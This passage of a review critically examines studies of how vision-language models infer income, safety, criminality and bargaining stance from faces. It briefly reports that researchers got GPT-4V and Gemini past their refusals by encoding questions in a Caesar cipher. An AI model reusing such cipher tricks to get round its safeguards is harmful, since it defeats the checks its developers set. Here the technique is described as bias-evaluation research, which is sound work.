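| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% | 3% |
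| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% | 28% |

Some of this is chance. If the discarded pairs were spread evenly, each safety pairing would have about 31 kept comparisons, and random choices would give whichever side was chosen more often about 57% on average. All four models were clearly above that. GPT-5 and Gemini had the strongest preferences on income and the weakest on safety. Their developers may have trained them to be more careful about judging who looks dangerous than who looks rich, or the models may treat faces as weaker evidence about safety than about income.

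### What the discarded answers could hide

Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the comparisons. Of those, 87% were refusals, and in the rest the model's choice changed when the pictures swapped places. The share discarded was highest for perceived safety, the question closest to moral character, at 35%, compared with 13% for income and 9% for education.

With 35% of answers missing, the result across all pairs is uncertain. If women won 80% of the kept pairs, their share of all pairs could be anywhere between 52% and 87%, depending on whether the model would have picked the man or the woman when it refused. A group needs to win about 77% of kept pairs to keep its majority even if every refusal would have gone against it. Most of the averages in the safety column are below that. Refusals are unlikely to be that one-sided, but a smaller imbalance could still make the results misleading.

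A hypothetical model would choose the White person in 60 of 100 pairs and the Black person in 40 if it always answered. But its developer has trained it to avoid disparaging Black people, so it refuses in half of the 60 cases. Its remaining answers favour the Black person by 40 to 30. These answers accurately reflect what users will read, but they suggest the opposite of the model's underlying preference.

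The researchers checked whether the filter removed some groups more than others. It kept men and women equally often, but the share kept differed between races by about 11% on the safety question. The equal totals for men and women don't show that the filter is neutral on gender, because discarding a pair of a man and a woman removes one of each. The totals would stay equal even if the model refused only when it would have picked the man.

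Other work shows that refusals can depend on who is in the picture. In *VISTA* (2026), the older model Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person looked Asian and 35% when the person looked Black. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models hardly refused at all. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which tested small language models, points out that a bias score that excludes refusals can't show such a difference. A study could at least show readers where the gaps are by reporting each group's refusal rate next to its win rate.

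### Guessing and recommending a salary

The other two tasks in REFLECT concern money and education, and their results depend heavily on the form of the question. In the multiple-choice task, the model sees one picture and picks a salary bracket or a level of education. DeepSeek-VL2, the fifth model, mostly repeated the same option, so its answers are weak evidence about bias. The other four guessed higher salaries for men than for women on average, and higher for White people than for most other groups. When the researchers sampled five answers per picture, the racial gap in guessed salary was 13% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 20%).

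The gender gap is less certain. Chen and colleagues recalculated the results many times with different random selections of the source photographs to get an interval for each gap. The interval for gender excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, compared with four for race. They give more weight to a measure of how far each group's answers depart from the overall distribution, for which every interval excluded zero. But that measure can't be negative, and random variation alone pushes it above zero, so an interval that excludes zero is much weaker evidence than it appears.

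When GPT-5 saw a man and a woman side by side, it tended to pick the man as more educated, but when it saw one person at a time, it rated the women slightly higher. We therefore can't use a bias measured with pairs to predict how a model will judge a single photograph, and most software would present applicants one at a time.

In the last task, the model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary based on a short biography and a portrait. The researchers combined 50 biographies per occupation with every portrait, for a total of 24,000 cases, and reported results for three models. Racial differences were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended considerably lower salaries for people who weren't White. Gender differences were usually smaller. A few very large recommendations can distort the averages, so the significance tests are a useful check.

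Chen and colleagues tested each occupation for an effect of race, of gender and of the two combined, which makes 18 tests per model. Llama had 11 results that were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, Gemini had six, and GPT-5 had one, about what chance would produce. So GPT-5 had strong preferences when it had only two faces to compare, but showed no reliable effect of race or gender when it had a biography. The tests look for consistent shifts and could miss differences that cancel out across photographs. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat the near-certain choices on income as a forecast of unequal pay.

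### Models that decline the direct question

A model that refuses to judge someone when asked outright may still treat people differently during other tasks. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations using 700 photographs collected through Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. In the explicit tests, models were asked about a person's income, education, politics or religion. In the implicit tests, they were asked to describe the photograph or complete a personal information form.

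The large commercial models of the time almost always refused the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o refused in 100% of cases, GPT-4V in 99.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 98.8%. Huang and colleagues count a refusal as unbiased. They then encoded the questions in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. GPT-4o still refused, but GPT-4V and Gemini answered the encoded questions, so their safeguards depended on recognising the wording of the question.

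All of the models answered yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether the first person earns more than the second. The researchers also asked each question in a reversed form that should get the opposite answer, so a model that answered "no" to both did not rank the two people. GPT-4o never ranked them in the 70 uncoded income comparisons. Gemini ranked them in 7% of those comparisons, and in 30% when the questions were in cipher.

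GPT-4o also described every photograph, and its wording differed between groups, but most of the distinctive words describe visible features. It used "hijab" and "headscarf" more often for Middle Eastern people, "braids" for Black people and "beard" for men. These photographs came from a search engine, so race and gender are again confounded with other differences between the pictures, and a description that mentions a headscarf may just be accurate.

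The tone of the descriptions is closer to a judgment of character, and the differences in tone were small. On a standard index of positive wording, GPT-4o's descriptions scored between 21.4 and 23.0 for the five racial groups, with the highest score for descriptions of Black people. Huang and colleagues write that the most pronounced biases in Gemini and Midjourney concerned Middle Eastern and Black people. Gemini's wording was most negative for Middle Eastern people, but least negative and most positive for Black people.

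The form task used no faces. The model saw a picture of a form with five of its 20 fields filled in at random, and guessed the rest. It might read that someone is Asian and enter "Buddhism". Huang and colleagues found their strongest biases in this task, and human raters helped them separate stereotypes from reasonable inferences, such as that a child is unmarried. But these biases are associations between words, and with only 400 forms per model, some of the strongest may rest on a handful of cases.

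GPT-4o, which declined every multiple-choice question, still produced different text for different groups, but VisBias gives little evidence that it inferred their character without saying so. Better evidence has to come from tasks where the picture is irrelevant. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the photograph as information about the user and then asks for something unrelated, such as a story. None of the models it tested refused, and GPT-4o's stories still gave men and women different jobs.

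Chen and colleagues used the VisBias photographs, which came from Google, to show how confounding can distort measures of bias. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same multiple-choice questions about those photographs and about a set of edited ones, and measured how far the answers for each group departed from the overall distribution. On salary, the departure for Middle Eastern people was 25.8 with the Google photographs and 2.1 with the edited ones. For men it was 11.7 and 4.7. On education, the departure for Black people was higher with the edited photographs (4.9 against 2.5). Clothes and settings can evidently hide a bias as well as inflate one, though they may not explain all of the difference, because the two sets don't cover quite the same occupations.

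### Is it the group or the shape of the face?

FOCUS keeps the jacket and the background constant, but it can't do the same for the face. When the editor turns a woman into a man, it makes the brow heavier and the jaw wider. A model that prefers to approach the woman may be applying a stereotype about gender, having learned that people feel safer with women, or a stereotype about face shape, responding to low brows in anyone. Albohn and Adams's program found more resemblance to anger in men's neutral faces than in women's, so a response to face shape would produce a preference for women even in a model that didn't represent gender.

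Morphed faces have the opposite problem. Their race and gender are nominally fixed, but Lehr and colleagues' competent-looking faces also look more masculine, so a preference for them could still be a preference for men.

Some evidence suggests that both kinds of stereotype exist. In the CLIP test by Hausladen and colleagues, race and gender affected the scores even though the versions of each face had proportions as similar as the generator allowed, which suggests a reaction to the group. But differences between individuals of the same group affected the scores more, which group stereotypes can't explain.

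In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues made androgynous versions of some faces and asked models to guess salaries. The gap between men and androgynous faces was larger than the gap between men and women. If the guesses simply rose with masculine features, the androgynous faces should have fallen between the women and the men. The pilot had only 36 pictures of each kind, so this is weak evidence against an explanation based on masculine shape alone.

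For morphed faces, researchers could remove most of the overlap with a little geometry. If *v* is the direction in which faces look more competent and *m* the direction in which they look more masculine, then

*v*′ = *v* − ((*v* · *m*) / (*m* · *m*)) × *m*

is what remains of *v* after subtracting the part that runs along *m*. In an invented example with two dimensions, *v* = (3, 4) and *m* = (1, 0) give *v*′ = (0, 4). Faces shifted along *v*′ should look more competent without looking more masculine, which fresh raters would have to confirm. If a model still preferred them, masculinity could not be the whole explanation.

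Perceived safety needs a different test because viewers recognise gender largely from the shape of the face, so no edit can change one without changing the other. Researchers could instead vary the brows within each gender and compare a man with raised brows to a woman with lowered ones. They could also show a single androgynous face and vary only whether the text says "he" or "she". Since the picture would be identical, any difference in the model's answers would have to come from what it associates with men and women.

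## Writing a life story from a face and drawing a criminal

People who judge a stranger's character usually also predict what the stranger will do. A shop assistant who thinks a customer looks dishonest also expects a theft, and may follow the customer down the aisle. The expected theft is a behavioural script, the course of action people expect from someone because of the type of person they seem to be. A script adds a goal and a next step to a trait, which gives the observer a reason to act.

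Researchers have mostly asked models who enjoys a task, who poses a threat or how someone spends a typical day, or asked them to generate a picture of a person with a certain past. They have seldom asked directly what a person in a picture will do next.

### From traits to wishes and decisions

Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, tested traits, wishes and decisions together. They used an image generator, FLUX, to make about 12,000 pictures of men and as many of women. The pictures cover 167 identities, such as "old", "tattooed", "Sikh" and "plumber", and 75 activities. Placing the pictures side by side gives more than 30 million pairs, about which models answer four types of multiple-choice question:

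| Type | What the pair shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | People engaged in activities | What is this person doing? |
| Perception | People engaged in activities | Who enjoys programming? Who is struggling with it? |
| Stereotype | Two plain portraits | Which of the two is honest? |
| Decision | Two people doing the same thing | Whom should I hire as a cook? |

The main tests used three open models with 4.5 to 11 billion parameters. On the perception questions, the models rarely answered that athletic people were struggling and often answered that old people were, which is reasonable for some activities. Other answers had no such basis. For example, the models tended to answer that Chinese people were bad at chess and that Muslims had trouble playing the guitar.

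For the stereotype questions, Raj and colleagues calculated a polarity score, which is the percentage of times a model picked an identity for the good trait minus the percentage for the bad trait. Christians scored −27 on "honest" against "dishonest" and −32 on "moral" against "immoral". Members of the mafia scored +31 on honesty and +32 on trustworthiness.

The result for Christians probably rests on very few answers. All their published scores are multiples of 1/22, which fits a comparison with 11 other religions using one male and one female pair for each. If so, across those 22 pairs, the models picked the Christian as dishonest only six more times than as honest. Coin tosses would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten, and with so many identities and traits, some gaps of this size are bound to appear by chance.

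A portrait also can't show that someone is Christian. The answer options named the identities, so the models may have been responding to the word "Christian" more than to a face. Raj and colleagues checked this by repeating some decision questions with "left" and "right" as the options. Many identities scored about the same as before, but some scores changed a lot or reversed. When the researchers removed the pictures, Llama 3.2 picked Chinese and Pakistani people more often and British people less often. The pictures therefore had some influence, but the stereotype scores don't separate it from the influence of the labels.

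The most useful finding in *VIGNETTE* is that models often didn't act on the traits they attributed to people. They associated Black, Moroccan and Nepali people with many unfavourable traits but frequently selected them for roles. They rated German and Greek people as capable but seldom chose them. Raj and colleagues conclude that a bias in one type of question does not reliably carry over into the next.

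Noise could also have hidden a real link. Llama 3.2 gave the same answer to three wordings of the same question only 59–70% of the time, depending on the question. With answers this inconsistent, trait scores would predict decisions poorly even if the model's decisions depended on traits. The difference in images could also have hidden a link, since the stereotype questions used portraits while the decision questions used scenes with clothes, tools and backgrounds.

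The evidence on newer models is thin. Raj and colleagues showed GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the open model Qwen3-VL 100 pairs of people cooking. They asked only whom to select, and left out the questions about honesty and morality. All four models favoured some identities over others, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about several, including professors, maids and handsome people. The results discuss more than 25 identities, so each appeared fewer than eight times on average. With so few appearances, rates near 0% or 100% can easily occur by chance.

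### Fifty stories about the same face

When a model writes a story about a person, it makes up the details itself. In *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping* (May 2024), Lee, Montgomery and Lai had GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that could accept images, write stories based on pictures of faces. Its stories about women and Black people were more alike than those about men and White people, respectively, and the stereotypes in them were mostly positive. Stereotyping was stronger for faces that people rated as more typically Black or more typically feminine. Lee withdrew the paper that November, so its results are best read as the starting point for two later studies.

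This team measures how similar two stories are by using a language model to turn each into an embedding, then computing the cosine similarity of the embeddings, as CLIP does for a picture and a caption. With 50 stories about each face, two faces from the same group give 50 × 50 = 2,500 comparisons. A higher average means that the stories about different people in the group are more alike.

*Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2024) illustrates its similarity scale with two pairs of stories. Two stories in which a woman called Maya starts a community garden in a busy city have a similarity of 0.97. A story about a man who finds a treasure map and one about an inventor in a café score 0.12.

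Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) followed up the withdrawn paper with *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*. They chose 40 photographs of Black and White men and women with neutral expressions, and 415 people rated how typical each face was of its race and gender. Four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, then wrote 50 short stories per face about the person's typical day.

The gender result held up in all four models, which wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote more uniform stories about faces more typical of their gender. The race result reversed in three models, which wrote more uniform stories about White people than about Black people, and the fourth showed no significant difference. Racial typicality made a significant difference in only one model, which wrote more varied stories about faces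 more typical of their race.

Lee and Jeon found the original pattern again with computer-generated faces, which let them change how typically Black a face looked while keeping it recognisably the same person. All three models they tested wrote more uniform stories about the more typically Black version. But the effect was small, between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, and in two of the models it came mainly from stories about women.

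Lee and colleagues suggest that models write more predictable stories about more feminine faces because people associate femininity with conformity and less independence, and models learned this association from their training data. The uniformity could also be a side effect of developers training models to write carefully about groups that are often stereotyped. A model that avoids anything unflattering has fewer plots to choose from, so it would repeat safe ones, such as stories about community gardens. The studies don't distinguish between these explanations.

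The stories say little about moral character, partly because the prompt asked about a typical day, when few people commit crimes. Basketball was the only topic that all four models in the follow-up linked more closely to one race. It took up a larger share of the stories about Black people, by at least 2.7 percentage points. No topic differed consistently between women and men.

Other prompts have produced worse results. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) lists words that its analysis identified as stereotypes in what GPT-4o wrote about pictured people. The list for Black men includes "gang-related", "trouble" and "homeless" as well as "jazz" and "athlete". A list of distinctive words doesn't show how often each one occurs, so a word that appears in only a few stories out of thousands could be included.

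### Who looks like a threat?

"Is this person dangerous?" is closer to a question about intentions. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight models questions of this kind about 1,505 photographs of real faces. Nine multiple-choice questions concerned law and security, such as whether the person poses a security threat, seems capable of violence, or looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. All nine offered "Cannot tell" as an option, and Khazaie and colleagues count it as the only sound answer to eight of them. The ninth asks whether an object in the picture could pass for a weapon, and they count "No" as the sound answer.

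They also asked open questions and had another language model flag biased replies. These are the results for law and security:

| Model | Sound answers | Free-text replies flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| Ovis2.5 | 84.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.8% | 6.4% |
| InternVL3 | 79.3% | 9.5% |
| CogVLM | 68.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 26.2% | 23.4% |
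| Llama 3.2 | 7.0% | 13.7% |

GPT-5.2 must have answered "Cannot tell" at least 85% of the time on the eight questions where that was the sound answer. When Lehr and colleagues showed GPT-4o two faces and gave it no option to abstain, it picked one as the likelier serial killer. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an option to abstain makes a large difference. Newer models don't always use that option more, since Qwen3-VL abstained far less often than its predecessor.

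Llama 3.2 scored 7.0%, less than the 11% it would have got by answering only the weapon question correctly, and it chose "Cannot tell" on the other eight at most 8% of the time. The low score doesn't show that it judged everyone to be a threat, because answering "No" to "Does this person likely pose a security threat?" also counts as unsound. Hardly anyone in a random photograph is a security threat, so a model could reasonably answer "No" every time without reading anything into the face.

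A fairer measure of physiognomy would be how much the answers change from face to face, but Khazaie and colleagues report only differences between groups. Averaged over the models, the rate of damaging answers to the legal questions differed by about 2 percentage points between races and between genders. They warn that a small gap can still be a large ratio when such answers are rare. In another part of the test, InternVL3 gave damaging answers for 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people. The researchers did no significance tests and did not examine whether people with low brows or downturned mouths got worse answers than others in their group.

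A model that labels someone a criminal may invent evidence for the label. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that wrongly called a picture of an African man a "mugshot" and used this to justify the label "Criminal". In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) paired real prison photographs from Illinois with unrelated Indian bail cases and asked four open models whether to grant bail. The models were highly confident in about 68% of their wrongful denials, though this alone doesn't show that the faces caused the errors.

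Inferring an intention from a picture isn't always physiognomy. In an example from *MA-CBP* (2025), a system for detecting crime on video infers that a man is shoplifting because he has lingered by a display of glasses, handled a pair and glanced around. The system may be wrong about him, but its evidence is his behavior, which would be the same if he had a different face.

### Drawing someone with a criminal record

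The criminologist Cesare Lombroso assigned faces to criminal types, and an image model can do the reverse by supplying a face for a given type. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to edit computer-generated portraits in this way.

The direct request was to make the person look like a member of a given race "with a criminal record" or "without a criminal record", with no text, signs or anything resembling a police photograph. A second request described a character in a thriller who turns out at the end to be either innocent or a person with a criminal record. The models complied with more than 97% of the requests.

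A model could comply and still avoid the stereotype by making the same sort of edit in both cases. To check this, Datta and colleagues used a separability test, in which they trained a classifier to tell two sets of pictures apart and tested it on new pictures, half from each set. If the sets don't differ systematically, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. To measure its accuracy when guessing, they split the "criminal" pictures into two halves and ran the test on those, then did the same with the "innocent" pictures.

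| Sets compared | Gemini, direct | Gemini, thriller | GPT, direct | GPT, thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and innocent | 46.1% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Criminal and criminal | 42.7% | 52.3% | 51.1% | 49.1% |
| Innocent and criminal | 76.9% | 70.7% | 85.8% | 87.2% |

On a balanced test, accuracy translates directly into a difference between the two sets:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of criminal pictures labelled "criminal" − share of innocent pictures labelled "criminal")

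At 70.7%, the share of pictures the classifier labelled was 41 percentage points higher for the criminal pictures than for the innocent ones. At 87.2%, the difference was 74 points. The figures in the bottom row have 95% confidence intervals of about ±10 to 12 points, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain, but all four results are clearly above chance.

The test detects a difference but doesn't show what it is. The classifier may have used scars, stubble, clothes, lighting or a frown. Datta and colleagues checked for such explanations in another set of pictures, in which the models had made people look gay or straight. Cropping those pictures to the face hardly affected separability, which was 85%, and separability was still 72% in pictures with neutral expressions. They don't report the same checks for the criminal pictures.

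The test also doesn't show the direction of the difference. A good thriller hides its culprit, so a model that had learned the genre's conventions might have made the character with a record look conspicuously harmless, and the classifier would have separated the sets just as well. Datta and colleagues chose not to ask people who looked criminal, to avoid encouraging physiognomy. Researchers could instead measure where each picture falls on the trustworthiness scale that psychologists use to morph faces. If the "criminal" edits moved most faces towards the untrustworthy end, the models would be drawing the common stereotype.

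The open model Qwen complied with every request, but a classifier had difficulty telling its innocent and criminal pictures apart, with accuracies of 54% and 61%. Its edits for sexual orientation were as easy to tell apart as those of the other two models. Perhaps Qwen had not learned a consistent image of a criminal, or its criminality edits varied too much for the classifier to find a pattern.

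### What the retracted research measured

Datta and colleagues compare their findings with attempts to detect criminals from photographs. Their example is a 2020 article by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall, *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, which the *Journal of Big Data* later retracted.

Training such a detector requires pictures of people with and without criminal records, and the two kinds tend to come from different sources. If only the first kind are police photographs, a classifier can score very well by recognising police photographs. Datta and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their first wording of the direct request did not forbid props, and a classifier could separate GPT's pictures with 97% accuracy. The researchers found mugshot backgrounds and placards with police text in the pictures, and accuracy fell to 86% once they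 banned these. GPT also refused far more often under the first wording, so the 97% compliance rate applies only to the later wordings. It refused most often when the request combined "Black" with a criminal record (79%, against 17% for "Black" without one).

High accuracy in a balanced test also wouldn't make a detector reliable in the real world, where criminals are a small minority. In a town of 10,000 people where 100 are criminals, a detector that is right about 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else would flag 90 criminals and 990 innocent people, so 11 out of 12 people it flagged would be innocent.

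A detector's claims about real people can be checked against their records, but the portraits that Datta and colleagues edited show people who don't exist. The study's classifier only had to identify which instruction the image model had received, so its accuracy is evidence about how that model responds to instructions and not about criminals.

### Sketches of invented people

The same paper tested whether stereotypes added to a picture reappear in text written about it. Datta and colleagues gave GPT and Gemini the pictures that the models had edited by race and sexual orientation, without mentioning the edits. They asked each to imagine the person pictured as a character in a novel and describe the character's job, personality, hobbies and habits in three to five sentences. This produced 28,472 sketches, about two per picture.

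Occupations in fashion, theatre and clothing came up more often for people edited to look gay, and soccer came up more often for those edited to look straight. Jewellery designers and fashion stylists were especially common among men edited to look gay, and nurses among women edited to look straight. Surnames matched the race that faces were edited to show, with Chen and Tanaka common for Asian faces and Torres and Ramirez common for Hispanic ones.

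Datta and colleagues compare occupations with log-odds ratios:

log-odds ratio = log(odds of the job in "gay" sketches / odds of the job in "straight" sketches)

An odds ratio shows which jobs differ most in relative terms, but not how common they are. If jewellery designers appeared in 6 of 1,000 sketches in one set and 2 of 1,000 in the other, the odds ratio would be about three, even though nearly all the sketches in both sets described people with other jobs.

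When asked directly about a sample of 150 faces, both models consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight, and they refused more than 90% of the time to say which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet they drew gay and straight people differently on request, and the jobs they invented afterwards varied with that difference.

The main text analyses the sketches only for race and sexual orientation. Nobody has yet reported what the models write about the faces with a "criminal record", so we don't know whether they would describe those people as thieves, give them shady habits or write about community gardens again. This would be the most direct test of whether a model writes a life story to match a sinister-looking face, and the pictures already exist.

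### Does fiction show what a model believes?

An illustrator draws a burglar in a mask and a striped jumper because readers will recognise the figure, without believing that burglars dress that way. A model that draws a stereotyped criminal on request may likewise be producing an image that people will recognise. In the terms used earlier for faces, it would be predicting an impression without attributing a trait to anyone.

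As with suits and wealth, the drawing is evidence of belief only if a model that holds the belief is more likely to produce it than one that doesn't. When asked to draw a criminal, a model that believed in a criminal look would draw that look, but so would a model that only knew the stereotype and followed instructions. The drawing therefore barely changes the odds that the model holds the belief. The same is true of answers to prompts like the one Chen and colleagues used, which told models to judge as society might, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes".

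The character sketches are somewhat better evidence, because nobody asked for a stereotype. The models could have given any face any job, but the jobs they chose depended on the face. However, a story has to fill in details that the picture leaves open, and a writer who wants a plausible character will use what readers expect. The sketches show that the models make the association by default when nothing is at stake.

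Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Datta and colleagues treat the refusal to infer sexual orientation as a possible "fig leaf" over the association. They are right that a refusal doesn't prove the association is absent, since developers train models to decline such questions, but it doesn't prove that the model holds a hidden opinion either. Similarly, a person may know every stereotype about gay men, use some of them in a comic sketch and still sincerely deny that anyone can tell orientation from a photograph.

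A system can be said to believe something if it relies on it across many tasks when the aim is to be accurate. By that definition, the case for belief is weak so far. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to judge threat when it had the option, and the open models in *VIGNETTE* did not consistently act on the traits they attributed. Neither finding is decisive, because the first may reflect trained caution and the second noise.

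A better experiment would show a model the same face in two tasks. In the first, the model would write a short crime story and cast the person in a role. In the second, it would estimate the probability that the person has a criminal record, given an age, a country and the instruction to be as accurate as possible. A model that follows the genre's stereotypes but doesn't infer character from faces would cast a low-browed man as the thief, but give him the same probability of having a record as anyone else his age.

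## Role-play with an assigned portrait

In role-play, the model talks and makes decisions as the pictured stranger instead of narrating a story about them. The user supplies a picture, called a visual persona, and tells the model that it is the character shown. The user can also add a second picture of the person the character is dealing with.

The main experiment of this kind used pictures of fantasy characters. GPT-4o bargained harder when it played a fiercer-looking character, and asked for less when its opponent looked fierce. The idea came from earlier work on people in virtual worlds.

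### The Proteus effect in people

An avatar is the figure that represents a user in a game or virtual world. In 2007, Yee and Bailenson reported that people begin to behave in ways that match the avatar they are given, which they called the Proteus effect. In their first experiment, participants with more attractive avatars stood closer to a stranger and told the stranger more about themselves. In the second, participants with taller avatars negotiated more confidently.

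The negotiation was an ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $100 with the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often reject splits they find unfair, so a greedy proposer risks getting nothing. The share proposers ask for is therefore a rough measure of how aggressively they bargain.

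Huber and Gajos (2020), in *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples*, repeated the negotiation and compared their results with the original ones. The 50 students in the 2007 study made similar first proposals, asking for $54 with tall avatars and $55 with short ones. In their second proposal, the tall group asked for $61 and the short group for $52. When the opponent then offered only $25, 38% of the tall group accepted, compared with 72% of the short group.

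In the replication, 1,334 online volunteers asked for $68 in the tall condition and $63 in the short one. Height did not significantly affect whether they accepted the unfair offer. Huber and Gajos report that the effect on the second proposal fell from 1.23 standard deviations to 0.34, but even 0.34 may be too high. With 2,668 negotiations split about evenly between the two conditions, an effect of 0.34 should give a test statistic (*F*) of about 77. They report 6.47, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.1.

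The volunteers also never saw their own avatar, only an opponent who was smaller or larger than usual, so we can't tell whether the result came from feeling tall or from facing someone short.

Other work supports a modest effect, including the meta-analysis *Avatar characteristics induce users' behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes* (2019). In *The proteus effect*, Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009) found that the height and attractiveness of avatars in an online game predicted how well their players did. This evidence is weaker because players of such games usually pick their own avatars, and good players may pick taller ones.

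The 2009 paper's explanation for the effect is that people infer from their avatar's appearance how they are expected to behave. A model could do the same without any sense of having a body. It would only have to work out what sort of character the picture shows and continue the conversation as that character would.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku as fantasy characters

In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They had GPT-4o write descriptions of fantasy characters and an image generator draw the characters from head to foot. They removed 739 unsuitable pictures, leaving 5,185.

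GPT-4o, Haiku and ten graduate students rated how aggressive each character looked on a scale from 1 to 7. The students spent about 2.7 seconds on each picture, so their ratings were quick impressions. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' average at 0.87 and Haiku's at 0.84, while the ratings of two students correlated at 0.77 on average. Both models were therefore good at predicting the impression a character makes.

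In the game, the researchers told the model that it was the character in the picture and asked it to consider the character's traits. The model then played four rounds against a scripted opponent, two as proposer and two as responder. The opponent accepted every proposal. Its own first offer was an even split, and its second kept $75 for itself. Each character played one game moving first and one moving second, for a total of 10,370 games. The researchers repeated the full set five times and averaged the results.

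GPT-4o asked for $63.47 on average, and for $0.8614 more with each point of aggressiveness that it had seen in its character. Between the mildest characters (1) and the fiercest (7), that comes to

0.8614 × (7 − 1) ≈ $5.17

GPT-4o's average rating was 3.99, so its fitted line runs from about $60.90 at a rating of 1 (63.47 − 0.8614 × 2.99) to about $66.10 at a rating of 7 (63.47 + 0.8614 × 3.01). Even when playing the gentlest creature in the set, it asked for well over half. Haiku's slope was $1.66 per point, or about $10 between ratings of 1 and 7.

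The link was fairly strong for GPT-4o, where aggressiveness accounted for 44% of the variation between characters in the average amount it asked for, compared with 29% for Haiku. But the amounts varied little, with a standard deviation of $2.84 for GPT-4o. Other changes to a prompt also affect how models play such games. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes experiments by Proverbio and colleagues in which four models, including GPT-4o, cooperated more when instructed in English than in Arabic or Mandarin.

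The models' wording changed along with the money. They used "we" more often when playing milder characters, and wrote less politely and more negatively when playing fiercer ones. Haiku's negative tone rose about seven times as much as GPT-4o's, and its positive tone fell about eleven times as much, but its politeness fell slightly less.

### Adding a picture of the opponent

In the second experiment, two copies of the same model played each other, and each saw its own picture followed by its opponent's. Sun and colleagues used five characters from each of the seven levels of aggressiveness and played every combination, which makes 35 × 35 = 1,225 games. GPT-4o asked for these amounts on average at the extremes:

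| GPT-4o's own character | Opponent at level 1 | Opponent at level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $57.11 | $51.77 |
| Level 7 | $68.90 | $63.77 |

A fierce character facing a mild one asked for $68.90, and a mild character facing a fierce one asked for $51.77. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o responds to the difference between the two characters and, like people, dominates the weak and submits to the strong.

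The table fits a simpler explanation. GPT-4o seems to have adjusted its demand separately for each character's looks, raising it by $1.62 per point for its own and lowering it by $0.61 per point for its opponent's. Making the opponent fierce lowered the demand by $5.34 for a mild character and by $5.13 for a fierce one, so the effect hardly depended on which character was stronger. If only the difference between the characters mattered, two equal opponents would ask for the same amount at every level, but they asked for $57.11 at level 1 and $63.77 at level 7. "Submits" is also a strong word, since the player still asks for slightly more than half.

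Haiku's offers varied with its own character ($0.79 per point) but hardly with the opponent's looks ($0.03 per point, not significant). After a rejection, the opponent's looks somewhat affected Haiku's next proposal, but its own and its opponent's aggressiveness together explained only 2% of the variation in that proposal.

GPT-4o's own-character slope nearly doubled between experiments, from 0.86 to 1.62, while Haiku's halved, from 1.66 to 0.79. The choice of pictures may partly explain these changes. Sun and colleagues picked characters whose demands in the first experiment had been closest to the average for their level, which left out the ones that fitted the pattern badly.

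It is also unclear how much of the opponent effect came from the picture. Sun and colleagues averaged each player's proposals over the whole game, and by the later rounds the players had read each other's messages. In one published game, GPT-4o played a smiling goblin at level 1 against a black knight at level 7. The goblin opened by calling the knight "big guy" and asking for $60, so it had clearly taken the picture into account. It lowered its demand to $50 only after the knight had demanded $70. Opening proposals alone would be better evidence, because only the pictures could have influenced them.

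### The unfair offers

Aggressive bargainers should reject bad offers, and in the 2007 study participants with tall avatars did reject them more often. The models instead accepted bad offers more often as aggressiveness increased. When the scripted opponent offered $25, each extra point of aggressiveness multiplied GPT-4o's odds of accepting by 1.44 (e^0.3643), or by about nine from level 1 to level 7. Haiku's odds roughly doubled over the same range.

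Sun and colleagues suggest that a character who has made unfair proposals may be more tolerant of them. That is possible, but acceptance doesn't seem to track aggressiveness closely. Weapons and visible teeth made GPT-4o more likely to accept, but so did smiles, which multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.8 for GPT-4o and 6.2 for Haiku. A smiling character may accept because it is agreeable and an armed one for another reason, such as greed, but the experiment can't show whether this is so.

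The different result in the games with two pictures may mostly reflect the offers GPT-4o received. The lowest share it accepted rose by $0.74 for each point of its own character's aggressiveness, but opponents also asked for $0.61 less per point, and so offered it $0.61 more. A player that accepted every offer would show most of the same rise.

### A face or a costume?

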